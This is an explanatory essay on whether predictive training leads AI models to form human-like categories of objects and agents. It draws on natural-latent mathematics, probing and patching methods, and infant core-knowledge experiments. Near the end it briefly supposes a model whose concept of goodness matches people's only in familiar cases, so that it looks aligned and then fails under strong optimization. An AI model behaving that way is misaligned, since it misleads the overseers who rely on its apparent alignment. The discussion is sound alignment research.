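# Do Predictive Training Objectives Converge on a Human-Like Ontology of Objects and Agents?

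## What would it mean for a machine to share human categories?

Many AI systems today get most of their training from predictive training objectives, which reward a model for predicting missing or future parts of its data, such as the next word of a text or a masked piece of video. The people who build and use these systems want something other than prediction, and they describe it in human categories, as in "don't harm a person", "leave other people's property alone" or "report what actually happened". A statement like these about what an AI system should do or care about is called an alignment target. It gives a system no guidance unless something inside the system corresponds to "person" or "property". Whether prediction alone produces such counterparts is an open question, and answering it requires some agreement on what would count as one.

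### Predicting text and video

A language model receives the beginning of a sentence, say "The glass rolled off the table and", and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did follow. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that word one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical settings to reduce the penalty over an enormous body of text. The penalty depends only on the probability given to the actual next word, so if the model comes to keep track of glasses, tables or falling, it does so because tracking them lowers the penalty.

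One example for video is Meta's V-JEPA, which Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Training hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, summarizes video as long lists of numbers, and another, the predictor, uses the summary of the damaged video to predict the summary of the hidden part. Predicting a learned summary in this way is called latent prediction, whereas in pixel prediction the model fills in the raw image, including every leaf and shadow. Garrido and colleagues hold that latent prediction lets the encoder keep what is predictable and drop low-level detail.

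Engineers call nearly any such list of numbers an internal representation, but philosophers tend to want more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. The map represents the city, and its owner can use it to find their way. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent ink supplies, because nothing its owner does depends on them. Formally, the information that an internal state R carries about a feature z is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about R: I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. Almost any two correlated things, such as smoke and fire, carry information about each other in this sense. So Yetman also looks for the system to use the information, and for the state to play a causal part in behaviour that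 holds up when conditions change a little.

### Making diamonds

In this field, an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a mind or model uses to represent the world, not the philosophical study of what exists. Every alignment target presupposes an ontology, and so do human wants. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what someone values, and is even capable of valuing, depends on the concepts they bring to the situation.

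The dependence is easy to miss while the ontology stays the same. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates it with a goal that looks easy to define, making as much diamond as possible. In diamond, each carbon atom has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the amount of diamond can be measured by counting the atoms bonded this way. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but nothing about nuclei, and the system's model of the world stores each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal can then be defined as maximizing the number of type 6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type 6 objects.

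Then experiments show that atoms have parts. A person would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. The counting rule doesn't allow for that reinterpretation. If the system switches to a model of the world built from quantum fields, that model has no type-6 objects to count. If the system can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence contains a gigantic computer, made of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to make diamond in that imagined world, outside the simulation, and Arbital does not say what it would do in ours.

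This is an example of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its model of the environment and its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc proposes translating states in the new ontology into states in the old one. Let U assign a value to each old state, and let φ map each new state to an old state or a probability distribution over old states. Then U∘φ gives each new state a value by translating it first and evaluating the result. In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four locations, then learns that there are five. A computer search for the φ under which each model best simulates the other mapped the new right-hand end to the old one, which preserved the goal, and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle ones.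 But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would not be computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also requires both ontologies to be written out state by state.

Ontology identification is the task of finding what in a model's own representation corresponds to a human category, so that goals or questions can refer to it. Arbital distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of from not knowing where diamonds are represented in the system's model of the world, and expects the second problem to cause trouble long before any new physics does. In a network that learned its representations from data, the second problem is there from the start, because no programmer chose which part of the model represents carbon.

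### Four tests of sharing a category

"Sharing a category" is too loose a thing to look for as it stands. It comes apart into four tests:

1. Readout: an observer can read the category out of the model's internal activity.
2. Use: the model's own predictions depend on it.
3. Boundaries: its edges fall where people put them, in new cases as well as old ones.
4. Few examples: people can single it out for the model with a limited number of examples.

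Suppose a model has learned only from dashboard-camera video, and researchers want to know whether it has the category "person". The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a given property from another model's internal activity. The researchers label frames by whether they contain a person, train the probe to predict the labels from the video model's activity alone, and test it on new frames. Even if the probe is right 98% of the time, a complicated probe might have worked out the answer itself from partial information in that activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks. In their view, even a clean success shows that the model encodes the property but not whether the model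 uses it.

To test for use, somebody has to interfere. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a piece of internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output moves. Say they copy the "person" activity from a frame with a pedestrian into the run on an empty street, and the model still forecasts an empty street. Then that activity probably isn't what drives the forecasts. They may run on something else, such as patches of motion at walking pace, and "person" has the standing of the ink in the Toronto map. (One null result doesn't prove it, because a network can hold the same information in several places.)

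Real networks show this gap. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied both methods to a vision model that had learned to count black squares and rectangles without error. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the activity at an object's location more than 90% of the time, yet swapping that activity no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but swapping the activity of one object could change the answer from one to two. So a model can also use information that probes recover poorly, and passing a later test doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. The images were simple and the model was trained on labelled counts, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but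 only some of those signals predict how people categorise.

Now suppose the dashboard model does use its "person" category. The category's boundaries may still be wrong. If everyone on foot in the training video kept to pavements and crossings, the category may exclude someone running across a motorway. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a fatal case of roughly this kind, in which a self-driving Uber killed a jaywalking pedestrian because, according to the paper, it had no concept of crossing a street without a crosswalk. The paper also mentions an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background. Probes can go wrong in the same way. Yetman recounts an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes on a language model told true statements from false ones with 72% to 97% accuracy, but did far worse on negated versions, in some cases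 below chance. The probes had apparently picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

People don't fully agree on the edges of "person" either. Arbital gives the example of a chimpanzee, which has a brain much like a human's but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Asking whether it is a person is largely asking how much to care about it. (The diamond-maker faces the same sort of question over carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.) The boundary test can therefore require a match only where people agree. Beyond that, somebody has to make a moral decision, which more accurate prediction won't settle.

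The few-examples test matters because nobody can label every person in advance, and any finite set of examples fits many categories. In the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's illustration, which Rane and colleagues retell, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a passing stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one, and nothing the linguist observes will rule any of these out. Twenty clips of pedestrians likewise fit "person", "adult" and "clothed thing on two legs". Yet people easily teach each other concepts from a few examples. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an avocado, and explains that one person can teach another the concept without presenting every avocado in the world because the learner can develop it from a few examples when both people experience the same phenomena.

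Researchers can measure how a model generalizes from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes an "inductive bias probe", which repeatedly fits a model to small synthetic datasets and examines how it extrapolates from them. A model that forecasts dashboard video might draw the boundaries of "person" correctly and use the category in its forecasts, yet still generalize to "adult" whenever someone tries to indicate "person" with twenty clips.

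### Measuring surprise

Babies can't say what they take an object to be, so developmental psychologists rely on violation of expectation, a test that compares their reactions to an impossible event and a closely matched possible one. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 experiment. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already tired of the full swing. When the box stood clear of the screen's path, the difference in looking time disappeared.

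Controls like that one matter because infants also look longer at things that are merely new. In another experiment, a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed where it was. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at this than at a box released on a platform, but not when the hand kept hold of the box in both places, so the sight of a box in mid-air doesn't alone explain the result. Margoni and colleagues treat novelty and violated expectation as separate causes of looking, and accept that experimenters must always consider lower-level explanations. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answers "not anymore", arguing that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions.

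The method carries over to video models almost unchanged. Researchers make pairs of videos that differ in only one event. For example, a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out in one video but not in the other. Instead of looking time, they use a surprise score, which is the model's prediction error on the video. V-JEPA encodes the frames so far and predicts the representation of later frames. The score is the distance between that prediction and the encoder's representation of the actual frames. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher average score, so guessing would be right half the time.

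Researchers can compute a model's prediction error directly, whereas they have to infer a baby's surprise from where it looks, so one doubt about the infant work doesn't apply here. But *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that the frame-by-frame surprise curves of several V-JEPA models looked much alike for the possible and the impossible video, which makes a verdict based on averages very sensitive to noise. Even a correct verdict is only evidence of behaviour, which different mechanisms can produce. Yetman imagines a driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point. She may have a map, or she may have tried every road, or she may take every right turn and live in a town where that works. Similarly, a surprise score can show that a model's predictions fail where a person's would, but researchers need probes and patches to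 find out whether the model fails there because it has anything like the category "object".

### What learners start with

Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that long looking at four months doesn't show where the expectation came from. Infants could be born with a concept (innate content) or with an architecture, learning rule or bias that makes the concept easy to learn (innate learning machinery). A newborn with innate content would already expect a hidden thing to go on existing, while one with only innate machinery, such as a visual system that groups edges that move together, might learn to expect this after some weeks of looking.

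Some AI models come with hand-coded objects in three-dimensional space. Garrido and colleagues regard these as one way to implement core knowledge, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for early, domain-specific systems that represent objects, agents, number, places and the like. V-JEPA starts without any coded notion of an object, yet it picked out impossible videos at better than chance, even after training on only 128 hours of footage. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't need to be hardwired. Their conclusion applies to built-in content, not to built-in machinery, since the designers still chose the architecture and chose to have the model predict latent representations rather than pixels.

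Infants are relevant to this question about AI because they are the only learners known to end up with human categories. If an expectation appears only after a certain kind of experience, that experience may teach it, at least to a learner with a human brain. If the expectation is present before any relevant experience, engineers may have to build it into a machine too. However, experience might also have taught it, and evolution could have built it in simply because an animal does better having it from birth.

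Babies also differ greatly from predictors. Babies have bodies and act on things. In one of the collision experiments that Margoni and colleagues describe, 11-month-olds handled three cylinders beforehand and so knew that they differed in weight, whereas a video model can use only a cylinder's appearance. Babies also live among people who talk to them. According to Rane and colleagues, two people easily understand what the other means by "apple" because they have had similar sensory, social and linguistic experience. Evolution also gave humans their categories and desires together, as Arbital notes, so seeing someone as a person comes with not wanting to be embarrassed in front of them. A predictor could acquire the category without that concern. The amount of data differs too. Large language models train on far more words than any child hears, but V-JEPA's 128 hours of video are fewer than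 a baby spends awake in its first month.

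## Why might prediction alone lead to objects and agents, and why might it not?

The argument that prediction leads to objects starts from the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit for an event with probability 1/2 and 10 bits for an event with probability 1/1,024. This is also approximately the length of the shortest message that would report the event to someone who had the same model. So a model that predicts better can also compress better, and any concept that shortens the description of the data will lower the penalty.

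### What an object is worth in bits

Suppose an object covers 100 small patches of a video image. In every frame, it moves left or right with equal probability, and all 100 patches move with it. A model that treats the patches as unrelated gives each one an even chance of moving either way, so it needs 1 bit per patch, or 100 bits per frame. A model that represents the object's motion needs only 1 bit per frame, because that motion determines how every patch moves.

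*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on why different learners form similar concepts, uses an extreme case to show how much simpler a description becomes when it tracks objects instead of atoms. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has around 10^25 degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough. The essay predicts that animal brains, video codecs and vision models will all represent bodies in space.

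Real video contains a lot besides objects, though. Put the object in front of a hedge on a windy day, and say that the unpredictable detail of the leaves costs 10,000 bits a frame whatever the model does. Finding the object now takes the total from 10,100 bits to 10,001, a saving of about 1%. The pressure to find it hasn't gone away, since those 99 bits are on offer in every frame. But the model has limited capacity, and if 2% of the leaves' movement turned out to be predictable after all, learning that would save twice as much as learning the object. (One attraction of latent prediction is that a model can leave most of the 10,000 bits out of what it predicts.)

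A model can also save the 99 bits without representing an object, by predicting the patches one after another, each from the ones before. The first patch takes 1 bit, and the rest need no more bits because each copies its neighbour's motion. This model has learned that adjacent patches move alike, but no part of it represents the object they belong to. The neighbour rule fails only when the object passes behind a tree, where there are no visible patches to copy and the model has to retain the motion across the gap. How strongly prediction favours objects therefore depends on how often the training data contain such gaps and whether the model has to predict across them.

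### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Compression gives a learner a reason to form a short summary of its data, but this doesn't imply that different learners will form the same one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that they often will, because the structure of the world favours certain summaries, known as natural abstractions. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the proposal into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a sled contains an astronomical number of molecules, but a few variables are enough to predict its speed. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these same summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners will learn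 and use approximately the same summaries. The first two claims are empirical, while convergence is at least partly open to mathematical proof.

The claims can fail separately. The world might abstract well even if people divide it up for reasons of their own. *A visual guide to natural latents*, an introduction to the mathematics, contrasts the difference between tulips and sunflowers, which anyone could grasp after glancing at a few plants, with the category of things that were polite in Victorian society. Nobody without the social background would quickly learn that category from examples. Alignment targets contain words of both kinds: "person" may be more like "tulip", and "property" more like "polite".

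### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its data but doesn't observe directly, such as the species of a plant when the data record only its height and colour. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner's latent variables must be translatable into another's. They divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions.

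Mediation means that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so once Λ is known, seeing X₁ does not help predict X₂.

The redundancy condition is that H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is again entropy. Either part of the data alone determines Λ.

Together, the two conditions require Λ to contain all the information that the two parts share, and nothing else. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, temperature is very nearly a natural latent over two well-separated regions. An observer can measure it in either region, and once it is known, the positions of the molecules in one region give no information about those in the other. Neither condition refers to similarity or distance, so relabelling the values, such as by changing the scale for height or colour, doesn't change the shared information.

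The 100 patches meet both conditions perfectly as long as they always move together. A fairer test adds noise, so that each patch independently shows the wrong direction 10% of the time, with Λ as the object's true direction. Mediation still holds exactly, because the patches' errors are independent. Redundancy over single patches is poor, because an observer who has seen one patch still has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ.

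But nothing obliges anyone to take the patches singly, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations for exactly this reason. Let X₁ be the left half of the object and X₂ the right half, with 50 patches each. The majority direction in either half is almost never wrong, and the uncertainty falls to about two trillionths of a bit. So the object's direction is, for all practical purposes, a natural latent over its two halves. (It still pays its way as compression. A frame now costs about 48 bits, 1 for the direction and 0.47 for each noisy patch, against 100 without the object.)

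Λ is not a natural latent if it contains too much or too little information. If Λ also includes the position of a scratch on the left half, redundancy fails, because the right half contains no information about the scratch. If the object can move at two speeds as well as in two directions, and Λ records only the direction, mediation fails, because the halves still share their speed. Some data have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals some quantity computed from X₂, and the two parts are otherwise independent. Two adjoining stretches of choppy water probably don't come close to meeting these conditions.

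### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners, Alice and Bob. They assume that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, that they give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts, and that each one's latent satisfies mediation. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything. They prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

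The intuition for the "if" half is that everything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, because his latent satisfies mediation. X₁ alone determines Alice's latent, and so does X₂ alone, so her latent is part of what they share. Bob's latent must therefore determine hers. For the "only if" half, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for its own connection with the other. Alice's latent must be recoverable from his in both cases, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

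The theorem still gives a bound when its conditions hold only approximately. If Bob's latent misses mediation by ε_med and Alice's misses redundancy by at most ε_red on each side, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about hers. That bound is 0.94 bits for two single noisy patches, which is nearly useless for a 1-bit latent, but about four trillionths of a bit for the two halves of the object. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the coin's bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits.

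This result is strong in one respect, since it covers latents that nobody has thought of. But being a function of Bob's latent means only that someone could in principle compute the object's direction from what Bob represents. The computation may not be simple, and Bob may not use the direction to make his predictions. His latent may be the raw left half of the picture, which contains the direction only in the sense that any video does. Of the four tests, the theorem bears on readout, and even there a simple probe might find nothing.

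Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more, though they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a system that must predict one part of the data from another through a narrow channel should tend to form it. It is also the largest summary that every part of the data contains, so a system that must cope with losing any one input should tend to track it. A model trained on video with pieces missing is in roughly that position.

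Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a more usable guarantee under narrower assumptions. They show that LeJEPA, a training method related to V-JEPA, recovers the world's latent variables linearly, so a simple probe can read them, even when the observations depend on those variables nonlinearly. The proof covers worlds whose latent variables change by a fixed rule plus random noise. Among those worlds, the guarantee holds only if the latent variables have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which excludes even an object that only ever goes left or right.

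A more serious difficulty is that the translation theorem assumes the learners' predictions agree exactly. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree that closely, and a model and a person are even less likely to. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post from the same research programme, shows that approximate agreement isn't always enough. In its example, Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits from input to output, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2^50. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, they are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

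Some readers replied that this is reasonable, because Alice and Bob believe very different things, and a little evidence can rightly change a person's concepts. The post also offers a partial repair, a way of constructing the latents so that Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value implies about the data. A version of the repair holds in general, but its proven bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Without a better bound, a small gap between two learners' predictions doesn't establish that their latents match.

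Even a perfect match on these latents wouldn't give a learner the category "object". The variable in the patch example records which way one particular thing is moving, but a learner also has to treat a marker, a car and a rabbit as instances of the same category. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) is motivated by a similar question. The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over the marker's parts, and the redness of a car over the car's parts, but what makes them the same redness? As a step towards an answer, the paper proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture of several kinds of data, and stays natural when the proportions change, it is natural over each kind separately.

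### From objects to agents

Goals can shorten a description, much as objects can. If someone walks across a town, turning left or right at each of 20 junctions, coding every turn separately takes 20 bits. If the walker is taking the quickest route to one of 16 equally likely cafés, naming the café takes 4 bits, and the turns can be read off a map. If the walker strays from that route at one junction in 20, encoding the deviations adds about 0.29 bits per junction, which keeps the total under 10 bits.

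From a single starting point, a table of 16 memorized routes would work as well as the map and the destination. From 50 starting points, the table would need 800 routes, and a closed street could make many of them wrong, while the map and the destination would still work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for this strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

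The walker's destination can be a natural latent. Suppose the walker goes to the same café on Monday and Tuesday, from a different random starting point each day. Either walk alone is enough to identify the café, which satisfies redundancy. Once the café is known, Monday's route doesn't help predict Tuesday's, which satisfies mediation.

Unfortunately, the same holds for a marble dropped twice into a bowl. It ends up at the bottom from any starting point, and the position of the bottom satisfies both conditions just as the café does. When something blocks the way, the walker takes another street, but the marble comes to rest against the barrier. If the training data contain no blocked paths, distinguishing the two does little to improve prediction, so the argument for agents, like the argument for objects, depends on what the data contain.

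The argument also doesn't pick out the things that people care about as agents. *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022) is an interview about Wentworth's plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, and it discusses cases including *E. coli* bacteria and financial markets. If an agent is whatever becomes easier to predict once an observer gives it a goal, then bacteria and markets may well qualify, though few people would think a market has feelings. Likewise, a model can have a variable for the walker's destination without representing the walker as a person who would mind being hurt.

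### Undetached rabbit parts

Quine's linguist can't tell by observation whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part, because wherever there is one there is the other. Asking "how many?" and "is this the same one?" doesn't settle it, because a translator who has chosen "undetached rabbit part" can translate the speaker's word for "same" as "part of the same animal as", and the speaker's answers will still be true.

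Training has the same limitation. One video model might represent a rabbit, another a set of attached parts that travel together, and a third a series of momentary rabbit stages. If all three assign the same probabilities to every frame, they have the same prediction error, so that error can't be used to choose between them. An engineer could add a preference for simpler models, but then that preference would decide between them rather than prediction, and how simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it.

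Wentworth and Lorell start from this indeterminacy, and their theorem partly answers it. If a model built on rabbit parts accounts for everything that the front and back of the rabbit have in common, then any natural latent over the two, such as the rabbit's direction of travel, is a function of that model's latents, however strange they are. They also observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must rule out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a way of narrowing down meanings, but it is disputed whether a predictor shares it too.

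The remaining difference, between ways of packaging the same information, can matter once a system has a goal, because systems with different ontologies could make the same predictions about every frame of every video and still act differently. An instruction to keep the rabbit safe means much the same thing in all three ontologies, but an instruction to produce as many as possible does not. A system that counts rabbits would breed a great many small ones, while one that counts undetached parts would favor large rabbits and one that counts stages would favor long-lived ones.

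### Whose purposes?

Concepts may also depend on what the learner wants. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners converge, they do so almost entirely because they are alike, not because the world divides up naturally. Its example is a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, in which a player moves a cursor and flips colours. If the score rewards black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, a short program for playing well will distinguish "top half" from "bottom half". If the score rewards white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, a short program will use "rim" and "middle" instead. The board, the player's view of it and the limit on program length are the same in both cases. Without that limit, a program could have a separate instruction for each square and would need none of these categories.

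In the discussion under the essay, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis agreed that a failure to converge across different goals would be evidence against it. But the defender said the hypothesis applies only to systems with fairly general abilities, which a program for a 36-square game doesn't need. On this view, each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow agents use different subsets of it, while more capable agents can use nearly all of it and learn new abstractions from it as they need them. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found uses for both concepts as their abilities grew.

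Another reader suggested putting both players on the same board. The player who cares about halves would then have to anticipate the moves of the player who cares about the rim, and would need the category "rim" to do so. This reply is especially relevant to language models, because much of the text they predict was written by people whose word choices depend on human categories. To predict how a character who cares about promises will react to a broken one, a model benefits from distinguishing broken promises from forecasts that merely turned out wrong, even if it doesn't care about promises itself.

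A model that predicts video gets less help of this kind, and it does have something like a purpose, which is to save bits. Suppose a child at the far end of the street covers five patches of the image. By the same arithmetic as before, representing the child as one moving thing saves 4 bits a frame out of more than 10,000. For a driver, though, the child may be the most important thing in view. Because the prediction penalty counts every bit equally, it doesn't reflect those stakes the way people's categories do.

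### Finer-grained predictors

People think in terms of rabbits partly because they can't keep track of anything much smaller. A learner with far more memory and computing power might not need the concept of a rabbit. At the extreme, it could predict a field of rabbits by simulating particles, without representing rabbits at all, much as Arbital's diamond-maker lost track of carbon when its model of physics changed.

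The defender who brought up infrared conceded that such reasoning would be correct, but answered that it might take exponentially more computation or data. A system can also save effort by using an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, but its predictions will then be wrong. The defender argued that reasoning must use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct. Chaos supports this argument. Small measurement errors in a gas grow so fast that an observer with ordinary instruments can't predict where a molecule will be a while later any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow.

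That deals with the particle simulator better than it deals with a learner whose categories are only somewhat finer than people's. Such a model might have 40 categories of rabbit, divided by age, coat and posture, and no category that covers them all. "Rabbit" would still be a function of what the model represents, as the theorem would suggest, but that function would be a list of 40 categories. Six examples of rabbits would cover at most six of them, so the model would fail the few-examples test even though it represents all the information needed to identify rabbits.

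### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* still predicts that learners will converge, but doesn't assume that the world alone explains it. It draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim quickly and efficiently. But their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which don't have one, are aquatic predators too but look very different. On this hypothesis, learners form the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but may form different ones if their architecture or training changes.

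Some of the pressures that shape concepts are nearly universal. Computation uses energy everywhere, which favours compression, and every learner is subject to the same physics. Other pressures depend on the learner's scale and senses. Human concepts centre on objects about a metre long that weigh about a kilogram, and on events that last about a second. An animal that relies on sonar will form different concepts from one that relies on sight. The essay suggests that aliens would probably have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects, and probably also of containers, tools and agents if they lived at a similar scale in similar surroundings. They would be likely to have concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they studied Earth or trained on human data, as today's AI systems do.

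Agreement between similar systems fits both hypotheses, so it can't be used to choose between them. A critic in the discussion doubted that the hypotheses differ as much as the essay suggests. In the critic's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and space, and nearly every learner faces them. If convergence required anything more, the natural abstraction hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting.

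The essay's best evidence that categories depend on the learner comes from image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers seemed to share people's categories until researchers searched for disagreements. They recognize photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make them confidently label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required a consistent answer across them. Fooling these models took changes that people could recognize. An elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur, for example, had green skin and spikes. The essay concludes that human-like visual categories do emerge from internet images, provided the architecture treats different scales alike. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that this added requirement came from the world, since real animals stay the same animals as they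 walk away from the camera.

A system that pursues an alignment target may carry out such a search, because optimizing hard for a category leads to unusual examples of it. The essay applies this to moral categories. Some people take Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, as a sign that training can find a general and perhaps natural abstraction of goodness. If so, training a capable learner on human data might partly align it. If the model's concept of goodness matches the human one only in familiar cases, the model could look aligned for a long time and then fail under strong optimization. The essay's author doesn't know which of these is true. The critic, who otherwise defends natural abstractions, guesses that "good" isn't one.

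## What do infants and newborn animals know about objects before they could have learned it?

Babies see objects disappear and reappear many times a day, so a baby who keeps track of a hidden toy may have learned to do so from experience, as a predictive model might. A better test is whether an animal can keep track of a hidden object before it has ever seen one object hide another. Researchers can run this test on chicks within days of hatching because chicks, unlike human newborns, can walk to where they expect an object to be.

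### Core knowledge of objects

Much of this research grew out of Spelke's theory of core knowledge. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes six systems, which represent places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each works automatically and without awareness, is ready for use at birth and keeps the same limits into adulthood. Other animals seem to have them too, which Spelke takes as a sign that the systems evolved long ago. An old system has to be useful to descendants living in different environments, so she expects its contents to be abstract, as with the object system, which applies equally to a car and a grape.

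Infants represent objects according to four principles. An object holds together as it moves (cohesion), follows a connected path without jumping from place to place (continuity), can't pass through another object (solidity) and starts to move only when something touches it (contact).

Young infants make little use of colour and shape to tell where one object ends and another begins. *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments in which infants of three and five months saw two touching objects that differed in colour, texture and shape. When the objects moved separately, the infants' looking and reaching suggested that they saw two things. When the objects stayed still or moved together, the infants treated them as one.

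Whether infants see a partly hidden object as whole also depends on motion. Spelke and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block, then took the block away to reveal either one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked equally at both. If the rod had been moving back and forth, they took it to be connected. A later version put the infants in a moving chair to separate the rod's own movement from the movement of its image. They connected the two ends when the rod moved through the room, even if its image stayed in the same place in their view, but not when only the image moved.

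For continuity, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found that infants of 6 and 10 months expect a hidden object to travel along a connected, unobstructed path. Infants of 4 and 6 months showed no such expectation that the path would be smooth, as inertia requires. The difference is interesting because a rolling ball demonstrates both. If infants were just absorbing the regularities in front of them, inertia might be expected to arrive about as early as continuity. (This is only a hint. Balls bounce and people pick them up, so smooth motion is a less dependable regularity than continuous motion, which never fails.)

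### Searching and looking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had hidden toys from babies and reached a very different conclusion, that for a young infant, a thing that disappears stops existing. Before about nine months, a baby who watches a cloth cover an attractive toy doesn't try to lift the cloth, although the baby can lift cloths and grasp toys. Younger babies do look for a moving object further along its path, but Piaget thought they were only continuing an action they had already started. If that action doesn't bring the object back, they don't try a different one.

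Younger babies might also fail to search because they can't organize getting the toy, even if they know where it is. Lifting a cloth to get at a toy means doing one thing in order to do another, and Piaget himself observed that skill beginning at about nine months too. So Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, wanted a measure that required no searching and whose results Piaget couldn't explain as the continuation of an earlier action.

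The swinging-screen experiment started violation-of-expectation research. It tested 21 infants, who were 5 months and 12 days old on average. Each sat on the lap of a parent who wore glasses that blocked their own view. The infant first watched a screen swing at about 30 degrees a second until looking time had fallen by at least half, which took about seven trials. An experimenter then placed a yellow box with red stars behind the screen. The infant saw a possible event, in which the screen stopped at the hidden box, alternate with an impossible one, in which the screen seemed to swing straight through the box. Each event was shown up to three times.

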